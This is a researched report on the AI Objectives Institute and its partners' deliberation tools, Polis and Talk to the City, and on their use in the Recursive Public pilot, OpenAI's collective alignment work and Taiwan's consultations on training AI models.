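# The AI Objectives Institute and its allies in pluralistic alignment and deliberative democracy

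## The institute, its allies and their two main tools

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) is a nonprofit research lab that looks for ways to make AI, and the institutions around it, serve the people they affect. It built Talk to the City, an open-source program that uses large language models to turn many people's free-text opinions into a structured report. AOI developed and tested it largely with other organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that designs and runs processes for public input into AI; vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic community that runs policy consultations; and the community around Polis, an older open-source tool that maps opinion through votes.

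These groups are connected by two ideas, pluralistic alignment and deliberation. Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems reflect the differing values of many groups, rather than one set that a developer picks. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and may change their views, unlike a poll or a vote. It has usually needed small groups and a lot of time. Polis and Talk to the City are attempts to keep some of its benefits when hundreds or thousands of people take part.

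### Founding and early agenda

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who did much to encrypt the web, co-founded AOI and became its chief scientist. He had been Chief Computer Scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the first Director of Research at the Partnership on AI. On his homepage, he described AOI as a new organisation for work on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism."

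An analogy links those two subjects. An AI system that optimises for a goal can do harm if the goal leaves out something people care about. In comments on an online forum, Eckersley applied the same idea to markets, where some bad outcomes look like the result of terms missing from the objective being optimised. Pollution is the textbook case, since a factory's profits do not reflect the damage downstream. Governments can try to add the missing term through taxes, subsidies or rules. But these interventions can backfire, often through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Eckersley called these failures "deeply analogous to AI safety failures" and wrote that AOI wanted fewer failures of both markets and regulators.

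He was replying to a critic who had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund assess grant applications. The critic had read AOI's early material as a plan to put AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda. Eckersley answered that AOI was trying hard not to have a political agenda, and conceded that its first communications had overemphasized market failure. Other forum users doubted the analogy. One pointed out that a market has no source code in which someone could edit the objective, and that its bad outcomes come from people who pursue their own interests and cannot coordinate on something better. Another noted that AI researchers can inspect a network's internals or copy it for testing, while economic policymakers have to treat people as black boxes.

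These are good objections to the idea that methods for aligning AI will carry over to economies, but they count less against the software AOI went on to build. If bad outcomes come from failures to coordinate, it is reasonable to build software that helps people find out what they jointly want.

Eckersley died in September 2022, and Deger Turan and Brittney Gallagher carried on AOI's work. *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), a news brief from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Turan, an AI entrepreneur, had signed on to lead the organisation. The brief summarised a Wired article, Greenberg's *A privacy hero's final wish* (2023), which presented AOI as the continuation of Eckersley's plan to steer AI toward "human flourishing." AOI published a research agenda in February 2023. It kept its original analogy under the new leadership,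 and *Ai Objectives Institute*, its profile on a donation site, still groups "AI, markets, and bureaucracies" together as large-scale systems to harness for humanity's interests.

### Where AOI placed itself

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) first presented itself as part of the AI safety field. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively, it described its strategy as differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before or alongside dangerous ones. AOI considered this approach practical because it does not require an accurate forecast of what AI will do, can start at any stage, and does not depend on fighting existing commercial incentives.

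The post set out three lines of research. "Sociotechnical alignment" covered AI designs that institutions can govern, including a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, which splits a task among bounded human and AI components with human oversight where they connect. "Scalable coordination" covered tools for cooperation and deliberation, including Talk to the City. "Human autonomy" concerned people's ability to judge and act for themselves as AI spreads. AOI planned no work on making models more powerful, and no interpretability or technical alignment research unless it was relevant to how AI and social systems fit together.

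AOI treated public deliberation as safety work because it saw existential risk as a problem that societies fail to coordinate on, and expected better deliberation and coordination to reduce that risk. It gave no evidence for the size of the effect.

Donors who support AI safety work have funded both AOI and CIP. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to philanthropists, lists four grants to AOI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype: $485,000 in the second half of 2021, $492,000 in the first half of 2023, $538,000 in 2024 and $312,000 in 2026. These total $1,827,000, all for general support. Other charities received the first two on AOI's behalf because AOI did not obtain its own nonprofit status until 2024. The Future of Life Institute, another safety funder, lists a further $500,000 for Talk to the City and Moral Mirror, a prototype for AI-assisted journaling, on its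 grant page *AI Objectives Institute* (2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $300,000 from Tallinn for CIP in 2023 and two grants of $500,000 in 2024.

### CIP, vTaiwan and Polis

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) began as an incubator for new ways of governing powerful technologies. In its founding whitepaper, it argued that existing approaches each sacrifice technological progress, safety or public participation. It proposed research on two fronts, value elicitation (finding out what groups of people want) and remaking technology institutions. AOI appears under both. CIP named AOI and Polis among the "complementary projects" it would support, and it was designing a "CI corporation," a company with capped returns for investors, in partnership with AOI. The two organisations therefore shared an interest in corporate structure as well as public input from the start.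 CIP also planned a citizens' assembly on how companies should deploy language models, an idea it soon developed into its alignment assemblies.

vTaiwan is older than either. It grew out of g0v, a Taiwanese movement of civic hackers, after a minister asked for a platform on which the whole country could deliberate. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, report that vTaiwan used Polis on the regulation of Uber and Airbnb, on online alcohol sales and on the non-consensual sharing of sexual images. Polis was one stage in a longer process that also included face-to-face meetings. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a more recent format, in which participants vote on Polis statements, discuss them, and then vote on the same statements again so that researchers can measure any shift.

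Polis dates from 2012. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods, its designers were responding to protesters' difficulty communicating at scale during Iran's Green Movement and Occupy Wall Street. They released the code under an open-source licence in 2016, after requests from the Taiwanese government. Anyone can now host Polis or develop a separate copy (a fork), so nobody has a complete list of its uses. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collects usable data from 271 conversations with about 8.6 million votes. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, ran the largest, asking 33,547 early supporters what it should stand for.

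### How Polis works

The organiser of a Polis conversation writes a short description of the topic and usually adds some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to one another, but they can submit their own statements, of up to 140 characters, for others to vote on.

Polis first builds a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells start empty, because few people vote on everything. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements.

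A row may hold hundreds of numbers, too many to plot. Polis therefore reduces it to two with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which the rows differ most. This produces a map on which people who voted alike are close together. Filling gaps with averages makes people who cast few votes land near the centre and look like moderates. To correct this, Polis multiplies each position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before.

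The software then uses k-means clustering to find groups on the map. This method places a chosen number of centres so that participants are as close as possible to their nearest one. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates them most clearly. To keep the display from switching back and forth as votes come in, Polis adopts a new number only after it has given the best result four times in a row.

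With the groups in place, Polis scores each statement. For every group it estimates the probability that a member agrees:

P = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward one half when there are few votes, so that two agrees out of two do not count as certainty. The group-aware consensus score is the product of these estimates over all groups. Suppose that a conversation has two groups of ten people and that everyone votes on four statements:

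| Agrees in group A | Agrees in group B | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 11/12 × 3/12 | 0.229 |
| 9 | 3 | 10/12 × 4/12 | 0.278 |
| 6 | 6 | 7/12 × 7/12 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 10 | 11/12 × 11/12 | 0.840 |

The first three statements each have 12 agrees out of 20, so a simple count would rank them equally, but the product is highest for the one that both groups lean toward. Each group contributes one factor whatever its size, so a large group cannot outvote a small group that rejects a statement. This property attracted people who wanted to find common ground in divided publics.

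The score depends on the number of groups. Unanimous agreement scores 0.840 with two groups of ten but 0.647 with five, so raw scores do not compare well between conversations. The score also depends on how Polis picks the groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* reports five opinion groups in a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation, which is the most the software can report. Gelauff found that the groups in an exported conversation cannot be reproduced from its votes, partly because each round of analysis starts from the previous round's results. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting closes.

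There are doubts about the map too. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that principal component analysis was never meant for the two-valued answers that Polis collects, and calls for methods that guarantee each participant a fair representation. The shortage of votes makes this worse, because most people's views on most statements are unknown, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. Polis also gives priority to statements that are new, that help to separate people on the map or that already attract agreement, rather than choosing at random, so an unpopular statement gets fewer chances to win support. These problems don't make the consensus statements wrong, since people did vote for them, but they make the finding that the public divides into three camps much weaker than the finding that most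 people in each camp agreed with a particular statement.

### How Talk to the City works

Polis can show that people agree on a statement, but not why. Its developers saw language models as one way to learn more from a conversation. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), they considered using models to summarise results, and found that limits on how much text a model could take in at once made the summaries worse. AOI started instead with what people say in their own words.

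In its forum post, the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) described its first idea, which was software that would cluster questionnaire responses by viewpoint and give each cluster a chat interface, so that a policymaker could question a simulated citizens' assembly. The version AOI put into use produced a report instead.

AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card*, a technical description from May 2024, sets out the steps. One of its examples is a union that asks members what should be the top priorities for improving workplace conditions. The union uploads the answers as a spreadsheet, and the program works through them as follows:

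1. A language model extracts claims, meaning single opinions. If a member writes that the rota comes out too late to arrange childcare and that the break room is freezing, the model should record two claims.
2. The program sorts similar claims into topics and subtopics, such as "scheduling" and "notice of shifts," and merges duplicates.
3. It attaches each claim to the passage that supports it, so that a reader can check the model's wording against the member's own.
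4. It compares groups of respondents who disagree and suggests possible cruxes, the points on which their wider disagreement turns.
5. It writes summaries and publishes a report that shows how many people raised each topic.

The second step changed most between versions. *Talk to the City*, a set of notes on the early tool, describes a technique called BERTopic. It converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the text near others with similar meanings. The UMAP algorithm compresses these lists into fewer dimensions, and HDBSCAN identifies the dense regions as clusters. The early reports showed the result as a map of opinions. On its *Talk to the City* page, the AI Objectives Institute invited users to move around the map and explore subclusters.

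In the later version, a language model builds the topic tree directly. *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, a summary of AOI's project with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, says that GPT-4 Turbo identified the topics and subtopics. A tree with plain-language headings is easier to read than a cloud of points, and the organiser can change it by editing the model's instructions.

That flexibility makes it easier for organisers to influence the results. Embeddings group texts by a fixed measure of similarity, whereas the later version lets the organiser set the number of topics, suggest their themes and decide how aggressively to merge claims. AOI intended the tool for leaders who want to avoid imposing their own frame on a discussion, but these settings give them a new way to impose one. The model also makes mistakes, mostly duplicate or misfiled claims, which AOI measured in its pilots.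 Links to the original quotations are the main protection, although they help readers catch distorted claims more than missing ones.

### What each tool keeps and loses

Polis records people's votes but not their reasoning. Every participant can respond to the same statement, so an organiser can say how many people agreed with it and in which groups. But two people may have opposite reasons for agreeing that a city should limit ride-hailing, and the vote matrix records the same +1 for both. In a conversation with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Turan argued that better democratic input would have to go beyond "tweet size length."

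Talk to the City keeps people's reasons, stories and qualifications, but it doesn't measure how many people agree with each point. If 40 people mention late rotas, the tool can't show whether the others agree, because nobody asked them. A suggested crux is likewise the model's interpretation of a dispute, and no participant has voted on it. The AI Objectives Institute ruled out using Talk to the City for anything like a secure vote. It also acknowledged that the tool lacked the back-and-forth between participants that can bring a group toward common ground.

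The obvious remedy is to use both tools. Talk to the City accepts Polis data as an input. One of its first public reports, for Recursive Public, a 2023 pilot with OpenAI funding, combined the two by letting readers filter arguments by level of consensus.

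## The OpenAI-funded Recursive Public pilot, 2023

Recursive Public was an experiment in public input to AI governance that ran in the second half of 2023. vTaiwan and Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, led it with a grant from OpenAI, and AOI supplied Talk to the City for part of the analysis. The project asked one group of participants what should come first in governing AI, and two other groups what AI should do when human rights conflict with local culture or law.

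### OpenAI's grant program

OpenAI's nonprofit arm launched Democratic Inputs to AI in May 2023, offering ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. OpenAI's announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by October 20 and release its code under an open-source licence.

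OpenAI described the experiments as not binding, at least for now, and told applicants that better methods of reaching answers mattered more than the specific answers. A team could therefore succeed on OpenAI's terms without changing how ChatGPT behaved.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of employees and outside experts chose the ten winners, whose projects ranged from video deliberation to a repository of test cases modelled on case law.

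In their grant proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House named Polis as their main tool and did not mention AOI or Talk to the City. OpenAI's list of recipients names the same two organisations, as did mySociety (2024), a British civic technology charity, when Shu-Yang Lin of vTaiwan spoke about the project at its conference. However, the final report, *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), describes AOI as the third partner, and one of its seven authors is Bruno Marnette, who led Talk to the City at AOI. AOI probably joined as a technical partner after the project had started, since the team added Talk to the City only after Polis had produced an unhelpful map of the first results.

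Chatham House contributed policy experience and recruited the youth participants through its global network. It also offered contacts from its AI taskforce, which drew on more than 20 countries, and planned to present the findings around the British government's AI summit that autumn.

### The idea of recursion

In this project, recursion meant feeding the results of one deliberation into later deliberations and decisions. The team argued that public consultations usually take one issue to one group over a fixed period and produce one output. This can work for a law that will stay in place for years, but AI changes so quickly that a recommendation may be out of date before anyone acts on it.

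If a large public consultation named transparency as a priority, a second group could debate what AI companies should disclose, and a regulator could use that group's conclusions to write a rule. The people first consulted could review the rule when a new kind of model appeared. vTaiwan and Chatham House planned to publish "snapshots" of opinion in October and November 2023, and to return the first to participants so that they could refine it or change their minds.

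Devine and colleagues summarise the pilot in six steps:

1. The team recruited an international cohort of 528 people, a youth cohort of 327 and a Taiwanese cohort of 212.
2. Participants used Polis to submit and vote on statements about priorities for AI governance.
3. Analysts and AI tools summarised the priorities.
4. Contentious issues moved to a second, narrower deliberation, which the team called a "deep dive."
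5. Analysts and AI tools summarised where participants agreed and disagreed.
6. The team sent the results to OpenAI, returned them to the participants and published them.

The fourth step did not work this way in practice. The deep dive asked what principles should guide AI on topics such as LGBTQ and women's rights, where human rights may conflict with local culture or law, and whether the AI's answers should vary by place. vTaiwan and Chatham House had already chosen this question from OpenAI's list in their proposal, so the international cohort's priorities could not have determined what the other cohorts discussed. The pilot therefore did not test the most important link in a recursive process.

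The Taiwanese track came closer. The organisers used the results of an initial Polis conversation to plan a face-to-face meeting of around 40 people in September 2023. At a grantee demonstration day that month, transcribed in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the team said the attendees included Indigenous people, new immigrants and officials from agencies that deal with AI. After the meeting, 36 more people added their opinions online. This was one useful round of feedback within a single track, but no decision followed that participants could review.

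### Who took part

The team had no recruitment budget. It found people through social media, direct emails, professional contacts and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and an Aspen Institute leadership program. It also relied on participants to invite others.

The international cohort came from 52 countries, but 52% of its members were from the UK. About 65% were male, and 52% worked in or around AI. Education and academia were the most common background, at 21%, followed by technology at 15%.

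Devine and colleagues defend this approach with vTaiwan's principle of "voices in the room," under which a consultation should include the main groups with a stake in a decision, whatever their share of the population. When vTaiwan discussed Uber, it made sure to include Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers. This is a reasonable way to find out which arguments a policy has to address, but it can't measure how common each view is. A group chosen this way also differs considerably from the broadly representative group in OpenAI's definition.

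The authors also conclude that a significant proportion of the general public wants to participate in AI governance. Their sample cannot support this conclusion, because people who accept an invitation to discuss AI governance are more likely than others to want to discuss it. The number of participants is also uncertain. The three cohorts add up to 1,067 people, but the authors elsewhere count "700+" in the online consultations. The larger figure may include people who signed up and never voted, but the authors do not explain the difference.

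### What participants agreed on

The international cohort agreed far more often than the others:

| Cohort | Subject | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for AI governance | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Taiwan | Human rights and local differences | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
| Youth | Human rights and local differences | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

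Many of the popular priorities were easy to support. Participants voted 77 to 3 for education about the benefits and limits of generative AI, 75 to 6 for laws to ensure transparency, and 83 to 4 for including civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers in global regulation. They liked a permanent international forum on AI but rejected having a world government or a single global agency supervise AI. At the demonstration day, the team said the most divisive priorities included pursuing superintelligence and focusing on existential risk.

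In Taiwan, most people at the face-to-face meeting agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased, but they argued over who should. Most also wanted users to be able to switch between different versions of an answer. They remained divided on whether a model should adapt its answers to local culture.

The youth result needs more caution than the table suggests. Firm consensus is defined as "70%+ agreement," which leaves it unclear whether shared rejection counts. Of the 262 young people who agreed or disagreed that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries, 207 (79%) disagreed. Similarly, 195 of 269 (72%) disagreed that it should follow a country's laws even if that country does not respect human rights. Both statements are presented as examples of division, although a large majority took the same side on each. The number of youth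 statements is also given as 51 in the summary but 59 later.

### What Talk to the City processed

Polis is most useful when people divide into groups with different voting patterns. The agenda-setting conversation was very broad and participants agreed on a lot, so Polis's map of the participants had little structure. The team turned to Talk to the City because it groups ideas instead of people. AOI and the project team used its early, embedding-based version to sort the international cohort's statements into nine clusters, including digital rights, AI and power, geopolitics and several environmental themes.

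An analyst, not Talk to the City, wrote the final descriptions of these clusters, and Devine and colleagues acknowledge that another analyst could have interpreted the clusters differently. The tool's own labels were less precise. It gave two clusters the nearly identical names "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation." After examining the statements, the team renamed them "Conservationism," for concerns about AI's own environmental impact, and "Techno-environmentalism," for uses of AI to protect nature.

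The map also left out most of the disagreement. The team included a statement only if it had more than five votes and at least 75% of voters had given the same answer, which reduced 389 statements to 250. The paper describes the clusters on geopolitics, international governance, and democratisation and security as notably more divisive than the others, but even these contain only statements on which voters largely gave the same answer. Policymakers looking for conflict would need to see the statements that the team removed.

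For the other two cohorts, Anthropic's language model Claude summarised the youth deliberation and people summarised the Taiwanese meeting. At a ministry meeting later that autumn, transcribed in moda's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, vTaiwan's Jia-Wei Cui said that Chatham House staff had put the international data into Talk to the City. As far as Cui knew, nobody had yet done the same with the Taiwanese results. The pilot therefore tested Talk to the City on short statements in English, and provides no evidence about how well it handled Chinese or discussion transcripts.

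### The problem with adding up votes

Claude sorted the youth statements into three themes and gave vote totals for each:

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 | 77% |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 | 71% |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 | 93% |

The first two themes are opposing answers to the same question, yet both pass 70%, so these figures don't show that young people firmly support both positions.

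Each total mixes votes on different statements. A participant who votes on twenty statements has ten times as much influence on the totals as one who votes on two. The same person can also add agrees to both themes. The result also depends on how many mild statements a theme contains. For example, 100 people might vote on four statements in favour of adapting to local context. Three are mild, such as a proposal that AI should know about local holidays, and each gets 90 agrees and 10 disagrees. The fourth proposes that AI should withhold information about women's rights where local law requires it, and it gets 20 agrees and 80 disagrees. Together they have 290 agrees and 110 disagrees, or 72.5% agreement, even though 80% of the group rejected the one statement that seriously tested the principle.

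A more basic problem is that Claude's totals cannot be the sums of all the votes. The statement about women's rights alone received 207 disagrees, but the three themes together have only 203. The four statements that the paper quotes from this deliberation received 919 agrees and disagrees, and the themes have 925 in total. That leaves six agrees and disagrees for the other 50 statements, each of which had at least ten votes, including passes. The paper does not explain how Claude arrived at its figures.

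Devine and colleagues report that Claude's summary closely matched those of human analysts, who found the cohort about evenly split between universal principles and local adaptation. Claude's general description may well be right, but invented or miscalculated numbers reached the published report twice. Someone checking whether a summary sounds right can easily miss such errors.

The votes on individual statements are better evidence. Participants rejected country-specific answers on women's rights by almost four to one, but voted 144 to 106 in favor of AI tools reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries. Many apparently accept some kinds of adaptation and reject others, which a single score for "local context" would hide.

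### Broad agreement and narrow decisions

The Recursive Public team concludes that the public broadly agrees on AI governance in general, but that this agreement may break down over specific decisions. They point to similar results from CIP's work with Anthropic. This pattern makes sense because people can agree on a broad statement while each imagining their preferred version of it. They can support transparency, for example, without agreeing on what a company must disclose, how much it may keep secret or who should pay for compliance.

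*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) supports the general point. It analyses PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about language models, and concludes that the effort to build one model aligned with everybody rests on an "illusion of consensus." It recommends asking people about specific values and the trade-offs they involve.

The pilot is weaker evidence, because different people answered the broad and narrow questions. The youth cohort may have disagreed more because of its members' ages, nationalities or political views. Taiwan and the youth cohort discussed closely related subjects, but Taiwan reached 70% agreement on 57% of statements and the youth cohort on 4%, which suggests that something besides narrowness was involved. A fairer test would have the same people rank their priorities and then vote on specific policies for achieving them.

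### Lessons for the team and for OpenAI

Devine and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had to act on the pilot's results, whereas vTaiwan's earlier consultations had usually fed into decisions by government or parliament. They wrote that future deliberations would need clear connections to outcomes that participants care about, and that they would need more time to test whether the results of one process could usefully feed into another. For a follow-up, they suggested bringing several communities together around one concrete decision at an AI company and giving them limited power over it.

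OpenAI drew lessons mainly about method. Many grant teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. This implies that companies should consult people repeatedly, which supports the case for recursion. However, some of the change may have come from differences in participants or question wording. OpenAI also reported that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access.

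It gave Recursive Public as an example of a process designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. It also cited the team's finding of both interest in using AI in democratic institutions and caution about giving AI systems and their developers too much influence. OpenAI did not take up the proposal to give participants power over a decision.

### What OpenAI did next

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team that would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into model behaviour. It also promised to work with grant teams on incorporating their prototypes. That April, in a talk recorded as OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), product manager Teddy Lee called the grant program the new team's launching point and said work on incorporating several prototypes had begun. The five grant projects Lee singled out as examples did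 not include Recursive Public.

The work soon centred on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document describing how its models should behave, first released in May 2024. OpenAI published a major revision in February 2025 and reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies. According to OpenAI, these studies directly informed some of the changes.

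OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) gives a fuller account of the company's method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and the largest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these differences into proposed changes and adopted some of them after an internal review.

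This went further than Recursive Public in that public input led to changes in a document OpenAI uses to train and evaluate its models, but it was more limited as a democratic process. OpenAI chose the prompts, whereas Recursive Public had let its international cohort set the agenda. Participants judged the answers individually, without discussing them. OpenAI also did not take its final proposals back to them, which it listed among the study's limitations.

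OpenAI later made more use of the participants' reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for judging answers to 986 prompts. One version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria, while the other selects up to four compatible, highly rated ones per prompt. *CoVal* warns that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study, people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

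In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI still described collective alignment as an area of investment. It said that many changes to the Spec came from public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs," but staff from across the company approve the final text.

The grant program thus clearly led to the Collective Alignment team and then to changes in the Model Spec. Recursive Public's contribution is much harder to trace. OpenAI cited the pilot when it summarised the program's lessons, but none of these publications connected a change in the Model Spec, or in a model's behaviour, to the pilot's findings. The methods OpenAI adopted in 2025 also differed from the pilot's, as they did not use Polis, Talk to the City or linked deliberations. The pilot may have influenced OpenAI's staff informally, through the demonstration day or their work with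 the team, but nobody has documented this.

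## Work with Taiwan's digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023–2024

While the Recursive Public team ran its pilot, Taiwan's government held its own consultations on generative AI. Audrey Tang, a programmer from the g0v movement, headed the country's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 the ministry partnered with CIP and adopted its alignment assembly, a public process that collects people's views on how AI should behave or be governed. AOI contributed Talk to the City. Unlike Recursive Public, these consultations had a government body that could act on the results and a state-backed language model that could be trained on them.

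### The assemblies on generative AI

CIP and the ministry first tried the format alongside the Summit for Democracy in March 2023. In a call with British officials and consultants a year later, transcribed as *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024), Tang recalled that most delegates agreed information integrity should come first, because a society that can no longer coordinate cannot deal with the other risks of AI.

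The main assemblies followed that summer. Tang described the usual procedure as three steps: a sample of citizens sets an agenda online, stakeholders discuss it, and the organisers turn the outcome into something that can steer an AI system. For the first step, the ministry spent a month asking people on Polis how they felt about generative AI. Online participants did not have to be 18 or older. In *Conversation with Obama Foundation* (2023), Tang said that many junior high school students and their teachers had joined in.

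The ministry then held a workshop in Taipei, followed by one in Tainan on 2 September 2023. Tang explained that it invited people who had raised very good points online to spend a whole day working out what they expected of AI. This is a sensible way to find participants with something to contribute, but the organisers decide which points are good. Tang also noticed that the two workshops turned out very differently, so neither could be taken to represent the views of the whole country.

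AOI made a Talk to the City report from the written opinions, with a translation feature for foreign readers. The report left out the richest material, the ministry's video recordings of both workshops. Talk to the City had no way to import them, and Tang told Turan that the video was on "a hard drive somewhere."

### Training a model on the results

Taiwan's government was backing a language model called TAIDE, and Tang wanted the workshops to shape it. The ministry borrowed constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which developers write principles and a model judges possible answers against them. The developers use those judgments to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the main model to produce answers that score well.

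Ministry staff therefore had to turn a day of conversation into a list of principles. According to Tang, this still took a lot of careful human reading and summarising. CIP had a partly automated procedure that used GPT-4 and separated recommendations a model could follow from those that concerned its deployment. For example, a constitution could include a request for answers that respect local customs, but not a request for age limits on a chatbot, because the company running the service would have to enforce them.

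In autumn 2023, Tang said that the ministry was already using the transcripts to align TAIDE. By May 2024, Tang described the work in the past tense and said that its reward models had brought out particular Taiwanese cultural concerns. Tang did not compare TAIDE's answers with and without the public's principles, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published Collective Constitutional AI, which compared a model trained on a constitution drawn from public input with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic's staff. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support across opinion groups into the public constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding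 and mathematics, but the model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, including age, disability and religion.

The two constitutions shared only about half of their ideas. Tang singled out a principle on disability that came from the public and was later used to train Claude 3 Opus. This is much firmer evidence of public influence on a model than there is for Taiwan's deliberation, which had no measured effect on the model. But Anthropic's participants voted without meeting or deliberating, and researchers decided how to merge their statements and reword them as principles.

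### What the ministry and AOI wanted from the tool

Turan visited Taiwan in autumn 2023, and the ministry published transcripts of two of the meetings. The first took place before the British government's AI summit in early November.

In the first, recorded by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang mainly asked that any public body be able to use Talk to the City by itself, "like Google Forms." Importing data was too opaque, and starting a large online deliberation cost too much. As a result, large organisations chose the questions, and civil society groups could only respond within the limits they were given. Tang wanted to reverse this, so that community groups could start deliberations cheaply and government could focus on answering them. Turan agreed to begin with a simple spreadsheet upload.

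Tang also wanted the tool to do more than summarize. Without the ability to find cruxes, or to put together proposals that bridge them, Tang said, it was "just a glorified focus group." AOI had used cruxes in a project with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. It found points on which interviewees differed and put those people in touch with one another, and Turan was delighted with the conversations that followed. In this use, the software only has to find a disagreement worth discussing for people to take up themselves.

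Turan's own priorities were accuracy and support for audio and video. The Michigan report linked claims to clips of people speaking, and viewers reacted to it much more strongly than to the text-only reports. Tang saw another advantage in video, since viewers may recognize sarcasm from someone's face that they would miss in a transcript.

Tang and AOI were both interested in chatbots that would speak for a group of participants. Tang had described Talk to the City as a site where visitors could talk with participants' "avatar, so to speak," and AOI had an internal prototype that did this. Turan was more cautious. Asked rhetorically whether such a bot would represent a community accurately, Turan answered, "Not necessarily. Probably not." People who tried the prototype also often did not know what to ask it.

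The question came up again at the second meeting, which moda transcribed. Isabel Hou, who was planning workshops with Taiwan's AI Academy, wanted to load several hours of interviews with opinion leaders into a model and let the public question it. Turan thought AOI could build a simple version within weeks, but wanted to add a disclaimer because the people it represented would say, "I would never say this."

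Wendy Hsueh, who ran the ministry's citizen assemblies, also insisted that results had to feed into policy, or the discussion would be pointless. Tang added that government guidelines restricted officials from putting public submissions into a generative AI system before it had passed an evaluation, so the ministry would start with internal tests. Turan thought internal use was the right place to start, and that the tool was meant to help a group make sense of its own opinions rather than to inform a decision-maker.

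The people closest to the project had trouble keeping track of it. When Hou found a Talk to the City report in traditional Chinese and asked where it came from, Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan did not know and said there were too many versions. Hou proposed that everyone record how they ran each test, a basic requirement for software meant to make public opinion easier to check.

### Bridging and misrepresentation

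Turan's disclaimer prompted Tang to defend some inaccuracy. Tang said people may dislike a paraphrase of their opinion for its tone or wording even when it keeps the meaning, but the same paraphrase may be the first version that people on the other side can accept. Tang concluded that building bridges and meeting in the middle "necessarily mean that there's some misrepresentation going on." In Tang's view, a good facilitator, human or machine, would move in steps small enough that nobody could say they had been completely misquoted.

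This is true of tone, but rewording is riskier when it changes the substance. Suppose a shopkeeper says a new bike lane is killing the business. A facilitator might offer "changes to the street should protect access to local shops," which a cyclist could support. The two have common ground if the shopkeeper mainly fears losing customers. But if the shopkeeper wants no bike lane at all, the paraphrase hides a disagreement that will return as soon as the council decides how much parking to take away. A useful test is whether the speaker would support and oppose the same proposals after the rewording as before it.

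Turan had a similar worry. By Turan's account, a DeepMind project on finding consensus had produced statements like "bike lanes are good." Turan wanted to know whether people would give up road space for the lanes, and looked for a way to measure whether a model had bridged real differences or just found "the most watered-down consensus."

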